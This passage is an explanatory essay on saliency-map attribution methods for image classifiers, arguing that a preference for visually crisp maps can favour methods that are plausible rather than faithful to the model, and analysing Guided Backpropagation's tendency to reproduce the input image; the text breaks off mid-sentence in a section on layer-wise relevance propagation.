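# Visual crispness as a hidden selection pressure on interpretability methods

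## What is a saliency map, and what would make one faithful?

A saliency map is a picture that gives each pixel of an image a score for its importance to a model's output. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. Researchers use these maps to find out why a neural network gave a photograph a particular label. A doctor might want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, or an engineer might suspect that a network recognises boats by the water around them.

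Many attribution methods exist, and they disagree. Given the same network and the same photograph of a dog, one method may produce scattered bright specks, another a neat outline of the animal, and another a soft blob over its head. Researchers and users have to choose between methods, and they often go by crispness, meaning that a map has little scattered noise, clear edges, and scores concentrated on a few connected regions. But the map is meant to help them learn about the network, and crispness is a property of the picture.

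### From a class score to a picture

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, one per pixel (or three, for red, green and blue). It computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, such as husky or sports car, and picks the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities, but attribution methods often use the raw score instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when generating images that maximise a class score, because the probability of "husky" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

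Their saliency map starts from an easy case. If the score were linear, $S_c(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Nx_N + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ would tell how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $i$ changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues displayed its absolute value, taking the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel.

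Plain gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, allowed that the static might be true, since the scattered pixels could really be central to the decision. They thought it more likely that the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to mean anything. Along a short path between two images that no person could tell apart, with the network classifying every image on the way correctly, the derivative for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the maps:

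$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Another simple modification, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. But if black has the value 0, the product is zero for every black pixel, however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, even though the map can never highlight the ball.

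Neither the gradient nor the product copes with saturation, where the score has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would show nothing, although $x$ is the only thing that moved the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for images, usually a black one) to the actual input:

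$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the toy function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, which is the full change in output. The attributions always add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

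Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Image networks commonly use ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input. In an ordinary gradient calculation, the backward signal stops at each unit that was off for the image. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also stop the signal wherever it is negative, which removes every path that would lower the activation they want to explain. They describe the result as an "imputed" version of the gradient, not a true one. The maps are sharp but, according to *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), less sensitive than plain gradient maps to which class is being explained.

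Grad-CAM produces coarse maps by design. Each layer of an image network holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the last layer that still has a spatial layout and weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it. They then add the weighted grids together and set negative totals to zero. In the networks they used, the result was a heat map of 14 by 14 cells, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes the result as lower in resolution than a pixel-level map but usually more informative about the class.

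The scores must then be displayed as an image. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The sign is informative for images of handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Smilkov and colleagues also capped the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels often have gradients so large that the rest of the map comes out almost black. Each combination of attribution method, settings (such as the $n$ and $\sigma$ of SmoothGrad) and display steps is a variant, and anyone with a standard software library can produce hundreds of variants for a single photograph.

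### Faithful or only convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still builds on this distinction and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

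Even usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects anything the classifier did.

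The gap also appears without such contrivance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on artificial images whose labels depended on objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A map that highlighted all the objects would match what the designers of the images intended but would be wrong about the network. A faithful map would leave the centre blank, which would look like a failure of the method.

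Asking people which map looks right measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead test the map against the network, for instance by deleting the highlighted pixels, or build a network whose workings they already know. Zhang and colleagues did the latter by setting the weights by hand.

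Jacovi and Goldberg caution against sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and someone who looks hard enough can nearly always find an input where it is wrong. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, measured for particular models and kinds of input. This makes sense for saliency maps too, since a variant can be more faithful on photographs of dogs than on chest X-rays.

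### Faithful to which question?

Two saliency maps can differ and both be right, because they can measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an investment example. Suppose a saver's capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so the next dollar should go into $x_2$. But if the saver has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and $x_2$ for only \$10,000. The gradient measures local sensitivity, while gradient times input measures contribution, and here they rank the investments in opposite orders.

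A user may also want to know why a model chose one class over another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur and four legs are evidence for both breeds, so they belong in a map for the first question but should fade from a map for the second. One direct way to make the second map is to take the gradient of the difference between the two scores, $S_A - S_B$.

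Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the drop in the score, on a deep network's classification of a handwritten digit 0. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit and produced the less scattered map, which they cautioned could tempt people to call it the better method. They then deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. Deleting pixels in the occlusion order affected the score more at first, but after about 20 deletions the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. Occlusion was better at finding pixels that matter alone and Integrated Gradients at finding pixels that matter together, so which map is more faithful depends on which of these it is meant to show.

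Some disagreements can't be resolved this way. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Their axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that every proof singling out Integrated Gradients fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance.

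### Putting a number on crispness

Crispness is easier to pin down than faithfulness. The commonest measure of how concentrated the scores are is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. As *H-Sets* (2026) applies it to a map with $d$ pixels, one sorts the absolute scores from smallest to largest, $\phi_{(1)} \le \dots \le \phi_{(d)}$, and computes

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\lVert\phi\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

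where $\lVert\phi\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the absolute scores. If every pixel has the same score, $G$ is 0. If one pixel holds everything, $G$ is $1 - 1/d$, which for a photograph is as good as 1. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) set out six properties that a measure of sparsity ought to have, and of the measures it compared only the Gini index had them all. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) brought the index to attribution scores.

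Other measures are cruder or more visual. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, reports the smallest share of cells that holds half of the total score, which was 1.9 to 2.8% for its own method and 6.6 to 8.6% for a competitor. It also reports contiguity, the fraction of the top-scoring sixteenth of cells that have at least one neighbour in that group. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) counts the pixels whose score is at most 5% of the maximum. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) saved the heat maps as image files and compared their sizes, since noise compresses badly. Clear edges help make a map look clean, so another possible measure is how closely the map resembles the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness.

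These measures are calculated from the map, or at most the map and the photograph, without reference to the model. A picture made without any network can therefore score perfectly. The *READ* paper used a fixed blob in the centre of the frame as a control, and it scored 1.00 for contiguity. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that edge detectors, which involve no training and no classifier, produce output that looks strikingly similar to that of some saliency methods.

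A crisp map can still be a good one. In the comparison of file sizes, the method with the smallest files also did best on the paper's separate test of performance. The attention-map study found no such pattern. Its least compact method scored high on correctness, and the paper concluded that compactness and correctness are unrelated. A handful of methods tested on one dataset is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The paper's more modest advice, to prefer the compact map when correctness and sensitivity to class are equal, is reasonable, but following it requires checking that they are equal.

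### Three pixels

A three-pixel example illustrates the danger. Suppose the pixels have brightness $(1, 2, 5)$ and the network's score is $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, which here equals 5. The network ignores the third pixel, which is the brightest.

The gradient is $(3, 1, 0)$. SmoothGrad averages to the same map because the slope is the same everywhere. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give $(3, 2, 0)$. Setting each pixel to zero in turn confirms these contributions, since the score falls by 3, 2 and 0. If a rival class had the score $3x_1$, the contrast map would be $(0, 1, 0)$, because the first pixel helps both classes equally. Each of these maps is correct for its own question, and all give the third pixel zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues require for any variable the function does not depend on.

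A "map" that copies the input, $(1, 2, 5)$, looks exactly like the picture, so a viewer would recognise the subject at once. But it ranks a pixel the model ignores as the most important.

| Map | Scores | Top-ranked pixel | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1, 0) | first | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | (3, 2, 0) | first | 0.40 |
| Copy of the input | (1, 2, 5) | third | 0.33 |
| Brightest pixel only | (0, 0, 5) | third | 0.67 |

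Choosing maps by their Gini index would rule out the plain copy, which is the least concentrated map in the table. But a single display step that keeps the brightest pixel and sets the rest to zero raises the copy's index to 0.67, the highest value possible with three pixels. The copy is then the crispest map in the table, even though all its weight is on the one pixel that plays no part in the decision.

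An example like this proves only that a map can be crisp without being faithful. It doesn't show how often this happens among the variants people actually choose from, most of which do use the model. For those variants, the effect of habitually picking the cleaner map depends on how crispness and faithfulness vary together. The habit helps if the noise in a map is mostly error, but hurts if the cleanness comes mostly from the photograph or from discarding part of the signal. When many people share this preference over years of papers and software, it becomes a selection pressure that determines which variants stay in use and get published.

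To state the question exactly, fix a set $V$ of available variants and the question the map is meant to answer. For a network $f$ and an image $x$, each variant $v$ produces a map $m_v$ with crispness $C(m_v)$ and faithfulness $F(m_v; f, x)$. Let $v^*$ be the variant with the highest crispness, and let $u$ be one drawn from $V$ at random. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[F(m_{v^*}; f, x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[F(m_u; f, x)\big]$$

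averaged over the networks and images that people want to explain. Is $\Delta$ positive or negative: among the available variants, does choosing the crispest raise or lower expected faithfulness?

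## Have saliency methods been chosen by how their pictures look?

When Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017, they judged its saliency maps by eye because, they wrote, there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps" (their term for saliency maps). They cited as precedents the papers that had introduced gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

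The SmoothGrad paper judged saliency maps on two qualities. The first was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. The second was discriminativity, meaning that if a photograph shows a monkey and a spoon, the map for each should concentrate on that object. In a random sample of 200 images, the paper found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some photographs, but the paper rated it lower because it failed on others, especially those with uniform backgrounds.

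Judging a map by its visual coherence assumes that the network looks at the object, so it measures plausibility. A faithful map of a network that recognises boats by the water would fail. Discriminativity is closer to a test of the network because the map has to change when the class changes, but the viewer still decides what each map should show.

Smilkov and colleagues also set the method's two parameters by eye. They compared maps of five photographs of gazelles and settled on noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, which seemed to balance a sharp map against the structure of the original image. They chose the number of noisy copies by looking for the point where adding more stopped changing the picture, about 50.

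Using 50 copies is fairly harmless, because more copies would only estimate the same average more precisely. Going from 50 to 100 cuts the random error by about 29%. Changing the noise level, however, changes the average itself, because the noise level sets how far from the original photograph the method samples the network. Maps made at two noise levels can therefore rank the pixels differently, and comparing the maps with the photograph can't show which ranking is closer to what the network does.

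Smilkov and colleagues were candid about their paper's limits. They granted that the static might accurately reflect the network, and that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for some unrelated reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. They put maps of more than 200 images online, and their main comparison included three photographs on which SmoothGrad made little difference.

They found that adding noise to the images during training also sharpened the maps, and they suggested penalising a network in training for large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels. Anyone who did either to improve the maps would be choosing the network, as well as the method, by how its explanations look.

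### Sharper maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have many quantitative tests, and papers that introduce a method usually report some. Three recent papers show where appearance influences judgments even when tests are available, but they can't show how common judging by eye still is.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, try to identify which parts of which training images were responsible for a prediction. They score how much a training step on one image would help the network with another, then take the gradient of that score with respect to the training image's pixels. They add SmoothGrad to make the heat maps "more visually appealing". In an appendix they concede, much as the 2017 paper did, that the noise they remove might encode real features of the model. For their main pictures they use 10% noise and 50 copies, citing the 2017 recommendations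 and their own grid of maps, which shows one pair of images at five noise levels and four sample counts.

Their quantitative test is good. They took 50 test images and paired each with the 20 images that would help it most as training examples. For each of the 1,000 pairs, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and trained the network for one more step. They then recorded the change in its loss, a measure of error, on the test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The top pixels did significantly better than random ones at every share from 10 to 60%.

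So the maps carry information about the network. But Bacha and George compared them with random pixels, not with unsmoothed maps, so the test can't show whether smoothing made them more faithful or only prettier. They also ran the test with different settings (5% noise and 30 copies) and a smaller network than they used for the main pictures.

Another of their experiments has a known answer. They added a coloured square to a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set, until the network classified ships with the square as dogs. As the share grew, more of the maps' highest scores fell inside the square. These maps were also smoothed, so the experiment supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the smoothing contributed.

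A blur plays the same role in *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026). The method alters a photograph in up to 500 small steps so that the network's score for a class falls, takes the total change at each pixel as a raw map, and then blurs the map. To show the blur's effect, Zhang and Günther looked at maps of a single face. With little blur the map was noisy, though its strongest scores already lay around the nose and mouth. A moderate blur gave what they call "a good balance between visual smoothness and localization fidelity", and the widest blur highlighted almost the whole face.

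The blur Zhang and Günther used, with a standard deviation of 7.7, was wider than the moderate one. They chose it to make their maps more comparable with those of Grad-CAM and its relatives, and to follow two earlier papers. This is odd, because the same paper argues that Grad-CAM's maps can mislead. Enlarging a coarse map to the size of the photograph assumes that each cell responds only to the pixels beneath it, but the paper shows that cells in deep networks respond to much larger areas. Matching the blur is still defensible, because a solid patch and scattered dots may score differently in a test that deletes pixels. But it makes the look of the established method's maps the standard for the new method's.

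FAME did well on such tests. Zhang and Günther deleted the highest-ranked pixels from 5,000 photographs and scored how far the network's performance fell. At 10% deleted, FAME scored 0.43 and the next-best method 0.27. At 50%, another method, FullGradCAM, was slightly ahead, 2.29 to 2.17. FullGradCAM's maps also overlapped more with the labelled objects, though Zhang and Günther point out that a network need not use every part of an object. They give no scores for the different widths when they discuss the blur, so FAME's lead is no evidence that 7.7 was the right setting.

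Appearance matters least in *PhaseWin*, by Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Their method cuts a photograph into regions, typically 50, and searches for the order in which restoring them brings back the model's output fastest. They advertise "sharper and less noisy attribution maps" than two rivals, ODAM and RISE, but they designed their evaluation to compare how well methods order the regions, whatever the heat maps look like. In one test, on a standard set of object-detection photographs, they restored the regions in each method's order and averaged the model's score along the way. PhaseWin reached 0.48, RISE 0.44 and ODAM 0.31. When they deleted regions instead, PhaseWin and RISE were almost level.

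These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. But the main case for PhaseWin is speed. A slower search scored 0.52 on the same test but needed 2,549 runs of the model per image, against 537 for PhaseWin. PhaseWin also produces sharp pictures, but nothing suggests that Gu and colleagues chose the method for that reason.

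Researchers now rely heavily on tests to compare saliency methods. In the two papers that smooth their maps, though, the amount of smoothing was still chosen partly by eye, and the reported tests do not cover that choice. This matters because the settings can change a map as much as the choice of method does.

### Why clean pictures persuade

People may prefer clean maps as a matter of taste, or because they take cleanness as a sign that the map is right. Research on graphs supports the second explanation. Lin and Thornton (2021), in *Fooled by beautiful data*, ran three studies in which people rated real graphs for beauty and for how much they trusted them. In all three, people trusted the more beautiful graphs more. The graphs included 439 from social media, 110 from news reports and 310 from scientific publications, according to Notes on Persuasion's *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*.

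Trusting beautiful graphs could be sensible, because careful researchers may produce both better data and better-looking graphs. In a fourth study, Lin and Thornton varied the beauty of a graph and its misleadingness separately, so that beauty gave no information about the data. Participants' trust still depended on how beautiful a graph was, but not on whether it was misleading.

Attractiveness seems to influence which pictures people choose, as well as which they trust. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) asked whether people pick the presentation of statistical information that they understand best, and found that people choose largely by attractiveness.

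Decoration alone does not explain the effect. Song, Cho and colleagues found in *Visualizing Trust* that colour made bar charts more credible than greyscale did, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoon-style bars made them less credible. People may be responding to whether a chart looks professional. If so, a crisp heat map would probably benefit, since it looks more like the output of a scientific instrument than a cartoon does, but the participants were judging bar charts.

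The best-known claim about persuasive scientific pictures has held up poorly. *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) reported three experiments in which people read articles about brain research and rated the scientific reasoning. They rated it higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph, a topographical map of brain activity or no picture.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes a large replication by Michael and colleagues that found little to no evidence for it. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several further studies that failed to reproduce it. According to BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013), the replications found no effect of the scan whether people read online or on paper,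 and whatever their age or education. The replicators suggested that a brain scan might mean no more than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know how scanning works. Alternatively, the public may have grown more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008.

These failures rule out the simple idea that any scientific-looking picture makes a claim more convincing. They also give a reason for caution about Lin and Thornton's causal result, which rests on one study, because the brain-image effect had three experiments behind it and still did not hold up. But most of the brain-image research compared articles with and without a scan. Lin and Thornton's fourth study is closer to the situation of someone choosing between saliency maps, who already has several pictures of the same decision, some cleaner than others.

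Pictures that carry no evidence can sway people in other settings too. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which people judged trivia statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". They more often judged a statement true when it came with a photograph of its subject, although a photograph of macadamia nuts doesn't show their ancestry. Several later studies have replicated this.

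User studies of saliency maps have had mixed results. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared people who saw saliency maps with people who saw none. Some benefit appeared in 55% of the 47, some negative effect in 30% and some null result in 70%. The percentages exceed 100% in total because one study can report several outcomes. The maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or bug in a model, and they rarely helped people classify images.

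Müller also found that saliency maps often raised people's trust in an AI system without improving how well they worked with it. Maps that are easy to use may even do harm. In some studies they led people to repeat the system's errors, and in one, people shown well-placed, interpretable maps agreed with the system whether it was right or wrong.

Yet the quality and display of the maps usually made little difference to how well people performed. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and with distorted maps. In another, only the more experienced radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with detailed maps than with coarse ones. In a third, when a model's weights had been scrambled, participants tended to ignore the maps and rely on the predicted labels, which suggests that a map's sharpness was unlikely to influence them.

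This is weaker evidence against a preference for clean maps than it might seem, because Müller's review was about performance and left out studies that only asked people which maps they preferred or trusted. People could favor prettier maps in every such study even if the maps had no effect on how well they did their tasks. Müller cites earlier work in which one explanation method did better when researchers measured people's opinions and another did better when they measured performance, so choosing a method by its appeal can mean choosing the less useful one.

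### Where the choice is made

Appearance can act as a selection pressure only if someone sees several maps and keeps one. This can happen at several points between a method's invention and its use, and the evidence is much better for some points than for others.

The evidence about the designers of these methods is direct, because their papers say how they chose. Smilkov and colleagues chose a noise level and some of their display steps by how the pictures looked. Bacha and George tried two ways of finding influential training images and preferred the one whose results looked like the test image. The other, called influence functions, often returned outliers, which they describe as "less interpretable". But a strange-looking training image can have a real influence on a network, so its strangeness is a poor reason to reject it. Bacha and George also had a better reason for their choice, because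 the measure they preferred had passed three basic checks, including a randomization test, in an earlier comparison.

Next, the designer decides which maps to print. A figure showing only the cleanest maps makes the method look crisper than it usually is, even if every map is genuine, and readers can't detect this from the figure. Smilkov and colleagues reduced the problem by printing cases where their method changed little and posting a large set of maps online. Zhang and Günther's main figure compares maps of two ImageNet photographs, a common practice that requires readers to trust that the two are typical. Their tests on thousands of images support the claim that the method works, but don't show what its maps normally look like.

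Reviewers then decide whether the paper is published. They may favour clean maps, but this is only an inference. If they respond to maps as Lin and Thornton's participants responded to graphs, a method whose maps look like static starts at a disadvantage. But reviewers also see the tests. In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues could say that no quantitative evaluation was possible, whereas all three of the recent papers report one. If reviewers now expect numbers, the pressure for clean maps at this stage has probably weakened.

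After publication, a setting can become a default. In 2025, Bacha and George used the noise level that had looked right on five photographs of gazelles in 2017, although they had a different network and took the gradient of a different quantity. Zhang and Günther likewise cite earlier papers for their blur. Software libraries also have to supply a value when the user gives none, and a published recommendation is the obvious choice. Users who accept that default are relying on an earlier judgement by eye, even if they have no interest in how the pictures look.

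Defaults also shape the evidence about which methods work. Grad-CAM appeared in 57% of the user studies that Müller reviewed and SmoothGrad in 21%, while most other methods appeared in fewer than a tenth. Researchers therefore know most about the methods that were already popular. If a method was passed over early because its maps looked messy, researchers may never test whether people work better with it.

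The user makes the last choice and can try many variants on the image that needs explaining. Unlike a designer, who picks settings before knowing most of the cases, the user can keep adjusting them until the map agrees with a theory about that image. Even without changing settings, professionals can stop looking too soon. In interviews that Müller cites, AI developers said saliency maps helped them find bugs, but some stopped searching once a few examples showed an apparent problem. A developer who can also adjust the smoothing may stop at the first map that makes sense, and a colleague who sees only that map cannot know how many others came before it.

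## How can a map become sharper while saying less about the model?

A saliency map can become sharper when an attribution method computes the scores and when someone turns them into a picture. At either stage, the sharpness may come from the input photograph or from discarding scores that made the map look messy. Researchers understand this best for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps still earn praise for their appearance. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), credits it with "higher interpretability quality with sharper visualizations" but notes that its maps do not discriminate between classes.

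### Redrawing the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared Guided Backpropagation with the plain gradient and with an older relative called DeconvNet. The three methods differ only in how they treat a ReLU on the way back from the class score to the image. Let $y$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that comes back to it from the later layers. The signal $T$ that continues towards the image is

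$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{DeconvNet}} = \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{Guided}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nie and colleagues call the condition on $y$ the forward ReLU and the condition on $R$ the backward ReLU. Four units show the difference:

| Unit | $y$ | $R$ | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
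|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B was active and counted against the class. Only the gradient keeps that fact.

On a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient maps of VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, were noisy and changed greatly from class to class. The maps from DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation were much cleaner and hardly changed. The usual account of saliency maps, that they approximate the network with a linear function, can't explain this difference, because all three methods produce the same map for a linear model, which has no ReLUs.

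To find out where the clean picture comes from, Nie and colleagues analysed a network that has learned nothing. It has $N$ small filters, each of which it compares with every patch $u_j$ of the image. The results pass through a ReLU and then an output layer, so the score for a class is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{ij}\,\max(0,\; w_i\cdot u_j)$$

Here $w_i$ is a filter and $V_{ij}$ is an output weight. Every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Going backwards through this network, the part of the map that belongs to one patch $u$ is proportional to

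$$\sum_{i\,:\,w_i\cdot u>0} h(V_i)\,w_i$$

with $h(V) = V$ for the gradient and $h(V) = \max(0, V)$ for Guided Backpropagation. Only filters that responded to the patch enter the sum. If $N$ is large, the sum is close to $N$ times its average term. The filters and the output weights are independent, so that average is the product of two simpler averages.

Take the filters first. Split each one into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Whether a filter responds depends only on the part along the patch. The sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so they cancel. The parts along the patch are all positive, because filters with a negative part did not respond, and so they add up. Counting the silent filters as zero, the average is

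$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w\cdot u>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

which points exactly along the patch. For the gradient, the average of $h(V)$ is zero, since positive and negative output weights are equally common. The backward ReLU keeps only the positive ones, which makes the average $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Guided Backpropagation therefore gives each patch the average map

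$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

The result is a copy of the patch. The copies, put back in place, form the photograph, whichever class the map is meant to explain (Theorem 1). The gradient averages to zero, leaving only random fluctuation, so its map is approximately Gaussian noise (Theorem 2).

A patch of two pixels, one white and one black, $u = (1, 0)$, illustrates the cancellation. Suppose four filters respond, two equal to $(1, 1)$ and two equal to $(1, -1)$, and each pair has one filter with output weight +1 and one with −1. The gradient is the weighted sum of all four filters, $(0, 0)$. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the two with positive weights and gives $(2, 0)$, which is twice the patch. For a class with the opposite output weights, it would keep the other two filters and give the same result.

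The recovery is not quite exact. Each copy has the same overall strength regardless of how bright the original patch was, and the proof recovers the photograph by assuming that all the original patches were equally strong. In a real image, dim patches would come out brighter than they were.

The number of filters this takes depends on their size. For filters with $p$ weights and an error of $\epsilon$, roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ filters are enough, ignoring some smaller factors. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. This is an upper bound, and Nie and colleagues got a recognisable picture from 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. If every unit takes the whole image as input, however, $p$ is much larger. A network with 4,096 such units gave only noise, and even 70,000 units, on a smaller image, gave a worse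 picture than 64 local filters. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, therefore produce clean maps partly because their filters are small.

DeconvNet ignores whether a filter responded, so the filters in its sum average to zero, and in this simple network it produces noise, as the gradient does. With max-pooling, a common layer that keeps only the largest response in each small window, DeconvNet starts to redraw the photograph too, because the largest response nearly always comes from a filter that did respond. Pooling therefore restores the missing forward condition, but imperfectly, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps.

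Adding layers changes little as long as the weights stay random, because the signal that reaches the first layer is still approximately Gaussian with mean zero and the same argument applies. In an untrained VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

The theorem does not cover trained networks, because their weights are not independent random draws. For these networks, Nie and colleagues argue from observation. The first filters of a trained network mostly detect edges, so patches without edges get no response and drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the photograph, often an object without its background. The map thus depends on the model in one respect, because training determines which patches remain, and it omits some background that a simple edge detector would keep.

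It is less certain in theory whether the map depends on the class. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random from VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that their incoming weights had nearly the same distribution. They infer from this that the map is almost the same for every unit in that layer, and so for every class. Two units are weak evidence, and weights with the same distribution can still favour different parts of the image.

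The experiments by Nie and colleagues are more convincing. Over 10,000 images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more with the gradient than with Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. The small difference counts against these two cleaner methods, but the gradient's larger difference doesn't prove that its maps are informative, because it also appeared in an untrained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

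### How the last layers drop out

Guided Backpropagation is one of a family of methods that replace the gradient with their own rule. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that most of these methods lose information from the network's last layers, where the network selects a class.

A popular member is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts with the class score and hands it back one layer at a time, as each unit divides what it received among the units that fed it. One widely used version, the $z^+$ rule, gives a share only to units that contributed positively. If $h_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, the relevance of unit $i$ is

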